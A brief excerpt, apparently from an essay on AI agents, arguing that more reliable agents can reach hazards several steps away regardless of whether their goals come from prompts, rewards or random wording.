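An agent could improve this much while its remaining failures still varied between attempts. But a more reliable agent can also reach hazards that are more steps away, whether its goal came from a prompt, a reward function or a random choice of words.
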